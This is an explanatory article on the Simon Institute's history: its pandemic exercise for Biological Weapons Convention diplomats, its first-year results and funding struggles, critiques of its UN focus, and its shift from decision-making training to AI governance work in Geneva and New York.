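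### The pandemic exercise

The founders put more effort into a tabletop exercise, a serious game in which players talk through an invented crisis. In his 2020 talk, Stauffer had said that a game on biological risks would start at the World Economic Forum and then go to the UN. By the launch, the founders were designing an exercise on pandemic preparedness for people involved with the Biological Weapons Convention. The finished version takes three hours and teaches players how governments and international bodies would respond to an outbreak of an engineered pathogen. The institute and the Geneva Science-Policy Interface secured a grant of 30,000 Swiss francs for the work.

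Recruiting players was the hard part. Three hours is a lot to ask of a diplomat, and the Simon Institute found that many diplomats would also have needed security clearance to take part. When a commenter on the update asked why clearance was needed, the institute replied but did not explain. One possible reason is that players might reveal how well their own governments had prepared, which officials cannot freely discuss with outsiders.

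The founders concluded that they should run the exercise in places where their audience was already cleared to talk, instead of hosting diplomats themselves. Such places are more often national than international, so they considered starting with countries' missions in Geneva and existing training programmes. The UN Library and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy had both invited them to run exercises.

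Officials probably did not play the full game in the first year. In its list of outputs, the institute says it "developed" the exercise, but "developed and ran" a workshop and a course. It planned to run the exercise three times with the Geneva Science-Policy Interface over the following two years, but it is unclear whether those runs took place.

In November 2025, representatives of the World Health Organization's member states took part in a pandemic game at the Geneva Graduate Institute, whose Global Health Centre led the session. They worked through a fictitious outbreak and considered how a future system for sharing pathogens, and the benefits that come from them, could help countries prepare. The game had a well-established host and dealt with a specific arrangement between governments, so it probably seemed closer to a diplomat's job than a general lesson in decision-making would.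 One session isn't enough to tell whether the host or the topic mattered more in getting diplomats to take part.

### How officials responded

In early conversations with the founders, officials asked for evidence and complained about lack of time, and some diplomats doubted that anyone can control policymaking. Stauffer concluded that the officials who lacked time were not necessarily unwilling, but would need extra support. A three-hour exercise or a course does not solve that problem by itself, because officials have to spend time on it before they see any savings.

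The doubtful diplomats had a point. The founders' own guide partly supports them, because it describes policy as the result of thousands of small decisions by people who do not see themselves as in charge. But diplomats who cannot control a negotiation still have to prepare for it, and how well they prepare can vary.

In later conversations, the founders also found that many policy actors understood less than expected about how risks are distributed. The Simon Institute summed up their reaction as a question: why focus on unlikely things when so much of what is already happening seems dangerous too? Talk of existential risk often put off the more optimistic policy actors, who wanted to concentrate on progress. "Look for worst cases" is not a good enough answer to the question, because whether an unlikely disaster should come first depends on how unlikely it is and what anyone can do about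 it.

A group of volunteers connected with effective altruism in the Netherlands got further with civil servants at the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The volunteers designed and ran the programme themselves, with feedback and advice from Stauffer, and it was not a Simon Institute project. They interviewed seven civil servants there, wrote two workshops on policy impact and better decisions, and built these into a ten-month "Impact Challenge". Teams of civil servants took the workshops, developed their own solutions to problems in the ministry, and were to present them to a judge at the end.

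The ministry paid part of the cost, and two of its departments gave guest lectures. The volunteers called themselves the "Impactmakers" and mentioned effective altruism only briefly, so that nobody would take the workshops for lobbying. Halfway through, they had delivered all the workshops but had no results yet. One volunteer worked at the ministry and could pitch the idea from inside, which the founders could not do in Geneva.

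## What did the first phase achieve, and why did the focus move to AI?

At the launch, Stauffer and Seifert gave themselves 24 months, until mid-March 2023, to show the first signs of impact. They expected to see five signs within a year and a half. Policymakers would use insights and tools from the institute's training, and would better understand catastrophic risks and longtermism. Longtermists would better understand international policymaking, individuals would improve their career plans, and the institute's research would pass academic peer review.

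The governing board would decide whether the founders had succeeded, and it could shut down the institute. Aaron Gertler, a commenter on the announcement, admired the commitment but found some of the measures "a bit fuzzy". Seifert agreed, because there were no baselines yet. He quoted board member Ralph Hertwig, who saw the board's job as finding out whether the founders "are visionary, entirely naïve, or full of cognitive biases".

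However, three of the six judges were close to the work. Nicolas Seidler directed the Geneva Science-Policy Interface, which employed Stauffer. Catherine Rhodes ran the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, which became one of the institute's main partners. Igor Linkov later led a project on existential risk governance that received CHF 50,000 from the Swiss government.

### The first year's results

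In spring 2022 the Simon Institute reported that it had run 18 events for 504 attendees, published 14 texts and received about CHF 144,000 (roughly $156,000). It had also built a database of 270 key contacts and accepted 66 people into a network on long-term governance. These figures measure activity and support, and none shows that an official decided anything differently. They are also a poor guide to how many officials the institute reached, since five of the ten talks in its list of outputs were for effective altruism groups or for research groups already concerned with existential risk or the long-term future.

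The rest of the update has some evidence on four of the five signs:

| Sign of success | Evidence by spring 2022 |
| --- | --- |
| Policymakers use the tools | None reported |
| Policymakers understand the risks better | Two international organisations said they wanted to understand them better |
| Longtermists understand international policymaking better | Researchers in Cambridge and Oxford sought the institute's help and described it as useful |
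| Individuals improve their career plans | About 33 advice calls, with three examples of people whose plans the advice may have affected |
| Research passes peer review | One paper accepted, two rejected |

Evidence is missing for the indicator that matters most for improving institutional decision-making. The institute met the peer-review test with its computer model of policy networks, but it had never meant that model for officials. The career examples are modest. One person stayed at a large French think tank instead of moving on, and another chose a master's degree in public policy over going into politics. The institute expected most of the value of its career advice to show only after a few years, and it described its estimates of its own impact as "at best, educated guesses".

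The Simon Institute promised a more systematic assessment for the third quarter of 2022. Neither that assessment nor a verdict from the board appears to be public. The institute continued after March 2023, so the board presumably did not vote to close it, but it is unclear whether the members saw the five signs or held a formal review.

### A workshop and a dinner

The institute gave most prominence to two projects that brought researchers and officials together. Neither taught anyone a decision method.

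The first began when Clarissa Rios Rojas of CSER asked for help with a workshop series. CSER was trying to build a lasting link between researchers on global catastrophic risk and the people who handle disarmament and disaster policy. The two organisations ran a two-day online workshop for about 30 people, half researchers and half policy staff from international organisations. Rios Rojas told the institute that its framing and facilitation had been instrumental. Afterwards the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and the International Science Council said they were interested in understanding these risks better.

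A commenter on the update called that last result "extremely non-committal", which was fair at the time. The result looks better in hindsight, because the same four organisations (UNDRR, the Science Council, CSER and the institute) later wrote a briefing note together on ten hazards that could escalate into global catastrophes. UNDRR presents the note as a response to growing demand, so the workshop may have been only one of several causes.

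The dinner took place in November 2021, during a meeting of the states in the Biological Weapons Convention. Biosecurity researchers from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford were coming to Geneva and asked the Simon Institute for help. It gave them practical advice and arranged meals with diplomats and senior people in the field, where officials could speak more freely than in the conference room. The main dinner cost $6,000 to $7,000, including staff time. A biosecurity grantmaker said they would have paid about $50,000 for it.

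That is a good return if the grantmaker's figure is right, but nobody paid that amount, and the figure came from someone who already shared the hosts' aims. It is evidence that longtermists valued the access, but it is much less clear what the diplomats gained.

### Too little money to build a record

Stauffer and Seifert said at the launch that they could use between $113,000 and about $2 million for 2021, and that the higher figure would pay for around seven staff. They ended up near the bottom of that range. They asked EA Funds for a total of about $600,000 across six proposals and received $46,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises wealthy donors on grants, turned down an application for network-building without comment. Founders Pledge, another adviser to donors, found the institute promising but thought its track record was too short to recommend it.

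According to the Simon Institute, funders worried most that it had little record of engaging with policy while guarding against possible harm, and that its plans were ambitious and public. The founders needed an organisation to be credible in Geneva, but this added to the worry because funders found an organisation harder to assess than two individuals and feared it would be harder to shut down if it failed. The EA Infrastructure Fund, one of the EA Funds, therefore paid for a minimal version of the institute so it could judge the results after March 2022. The founders also agreed not to pursue other grants above CHF 100,000 until then.

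The first year was a weak test of the original plan. Seifert was the only full-time employee, with a salary guaranteed until June 2022. Stauffer also had a job at the University of Geneva and could give the institute at most 60% of a working week. The funders reasonably wanted a track record first, but two people with that little time could hardly run a training programme and also follow up with the officials they had trained.

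In their update, the founders responded to the worry about harm. They thought the most likely harm would come from events or framings that confused important ideas, put off allies or drew effort towards unpromising opportunities. They also admitted they might discourage other groups by claiming too much of the field, and lacked the staff to handle a public crisis. Their safeguards were to make no policy recommendations of their own and to work with subject experts whenever they offered policy ideas. They said longtermists with experience of international policy did not find the work especially risky, while people who knew the UN less well worried more.

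People who know the UN are probably better judges of what would offend a diplomat. They may also be more comfortable with work that resembles their own. A quiet first year offers some reassurance about blunders, but less about confused ideas or groups that never formed, because those could go unnoticed.

### Does the UN matter?

The commenter who had called the workshop's result non-committal criticized the whole update in deliberately blunt terms. Their bigger concern was the UN itself, which they suspected was mediocre and not very relevant. New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, came about outside the UN framework, and the Biological Weapons Convention has a tiny budget. The United States often prefers to act on its own. On AI, the commenter thought that restraint by the United States, China and perhaps Britain might be enough to leave the world in a decent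 position.

The founders had partly answered this in their launch announcement by arguing that international norms and standards shape what national governments do. In the update, they described the UN more cautiously, as a source of symbolism with some power to set agendas and design policy. They left the full case for a later post. The commenter wanted something more definite, such as an estimate of how much $4 million for the institute would improve the UN process it hoped to influence.

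The other doubt was about credit. Because the institute worked mostly through collaborations, the commenter could not tell what it had added, either by its counterfactual value (what would have been lost without it) or by its Shapley value, which is a way of dividing credit for a joint result. An invented example shows the difference. Suppose the CSER workshop was worth 100 with both organisations, 80 with CSER alone and nothing with the institute alone. Removing the institute loses 20 and removing CSER loses 100, so the counterfactual values add up to 120, more than the workshop was worth. The Shapley value averages what each partner adds when it joins first and when it joins second:

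- Simon Institute: (0 + 20) / 2 = 10
- CSER: (80 + 100) / 2 = 90

The real numbers are unknown, but CSER had already begun the project when it approached the institute, so the institute's share was probably smaller than CSER's. The institute can claim more credit for the dinner, which it convened alone.

Seifert thanked the commenter but did not answer the objections, saying that a full reply was "continuously not the best use of time". He accepted that the commenter might "understandably remain on the fence". Despite these objections, the commenter had thought a grant made sense as a bet on a small chance of a large success, and later wrote that the critique had held a young organisation to a standard that was "in some sense inhuman".

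### From better decisions to existential risk

By the time of this exchange, the institute had already changed direction. In 2021 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, published *Our Common Agenda*, a report on reforming international cooperation that addressed future generations and existential risk. The institute credited the inclusion of those ideas to the philosopher Toby Ord and staff from CSER and the Future of Life Institute, who had personal contacts in Guterres's office, rather than to its own work. The institute counted 17 of the report's 69 proposals as directly relevant to longtermist goals.

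The founders had planned to approach the organisations that would carry out the agenda, but those organisations approached them instead, and Guterres's office asked them to contribute. The Simon Institute decided to make this its main work until after the Summit of the Future, then scheduled for September 2023. It planned to brief the UN's advisory board on multilateralism, help with a first UN report on global risks, and look for governments willing to support the subject.

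This reversed the order of the 2021 theory of change, which started with better decision-making. The founders could now work directly on policy agendas. One lesson in their update was that, with the right framing or opportunity, they could focus on long-term issues from the start. Decision support had been a tactful way to raise those issues, but the UN had now begun discussing them itself. That probably explains the shift better than any finding about whether the training worked.

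They still preferred to talk about risk in general. They said this suited international discussion better than a focus on AI or engineered pathogens, and kept others from seeing them as partisan. Even so, the most ambitious of three budgets in the update, at about CHF 8 million, already included specialist teams for biosecurity and AI governance.

### From existential risk to AI

The institute's next work was somewhere between the two. During the 2022–2023 review of the Sendai Framework, the UN's agreement on reducing disaster risk, it produced a study that UNDRR's *Existential risk and rapid technological change* describes as being about biotechnology and AI. In January 2023 it held a workshop on managing the risks of both technologies and bringing forecasting into the UN's development goals.

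According to Digital Watch, the Simon Institute narrowed its focus to AI governance in 2023 because it recognised AI as "one of the most consequential technologies of our time". That explains why AI deserved attention, but not what had happened to the institute's worry about seeming partisan. Part of the answer may be that governments had begun to discuss AI risk themselves. *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, credits the 2023 Bletchley Declaration with giving countries a shared vocabulary for the risks of the most advanced systems. But the declaration came only in November, and Digital Watch doesn't give the month of the institute's decision, so the decision could just as well have come first.

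The institute had received larger grants by then, but the record does not show that funders steered it towards AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) listed $381,000 from the donor Jaan Tallinn for general support, from a process designed to favour projects that at least one adviser was excited about. By July 2022 the institute had also received $820,000 from the FTX Future Fund, according to the EA Forum's page on the institute. Both grants came in the year when the institute was still arguing for general risk governance. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, recommended $1,461,194 over two years and filed the grant under risks from advanced AI, but also described the institute as working on global catastrophic risks.

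It is not publicly known whether the Simon Institute received the full $820,000 from the Future Fund, or gave any of it back. The fund belonged to the philanthropic arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business, and its team resigned on 11 November 2022, the day the FTX exchange filed for bankruptcy. Some researchers never got the money the fund had promised them, and others tried to repay their grants before they were ordered to, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's (2023) summary of a Reuters report. The deadline for FTX to reclaim money from grantees passed in November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, a post on the EA Forum. The sum mattered because the founders had put the cost of working full-time for two years at about $650,000, which Tallinn's grant alone would not have covered.

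Tallinn's advisers backed the institute again three years later, recommending $400,000 in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

### Diplomats as students of AI

The institute still teaches diplomats, far more often than in its first year. According to Digital Watch, by 2025 it had given a three-part series of AI briefings for countries' missions in Geneva and courses for missions in New York, in English and French. It had also shown diplomats live demonstrations of what AI systems can do. It also still links researchers with policymakers, which Giving What We Can's *Simon Institute* lists among its main activities.

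The content of the institute's work has changed more than its audience. The founders began by arguing that officials had too much information and needed help using it. The institute now summarises the latest science on AI for officials and turns it into advice, which is closer to what the founders said other think tanks did. A good summary can also help with this problem, because it saves a busy diplomat the work of selecting and interpreting information. But a briefing on computing power covers one subject, so it is less widely useful than a course on weighing criteria, which a diplomat could have applied to any subject.

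The institute has also dropped its rule against making recommendations. Its profile on Every.org, a donation site, lists developing policy recommendations among its activities. In 2024 it commented on successive drafts of the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology. That compact and parallel talks led to a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the institute advised on the design of both in 2025.

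The doubt about the UN applies to these bodies too. The United States opposed the Dialogue when the UN launched it in September 2025, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* by CSIS, another US think tank. The UN still convened a panel of 40 experts in February 2026 and opened the first Dialogue that July, The Stack (2026) reported. The institute has run workshops for the diplomats involved on negotiating over the two bodies. Of all its present work, these workshops most resemble the decision support it set out to provide.
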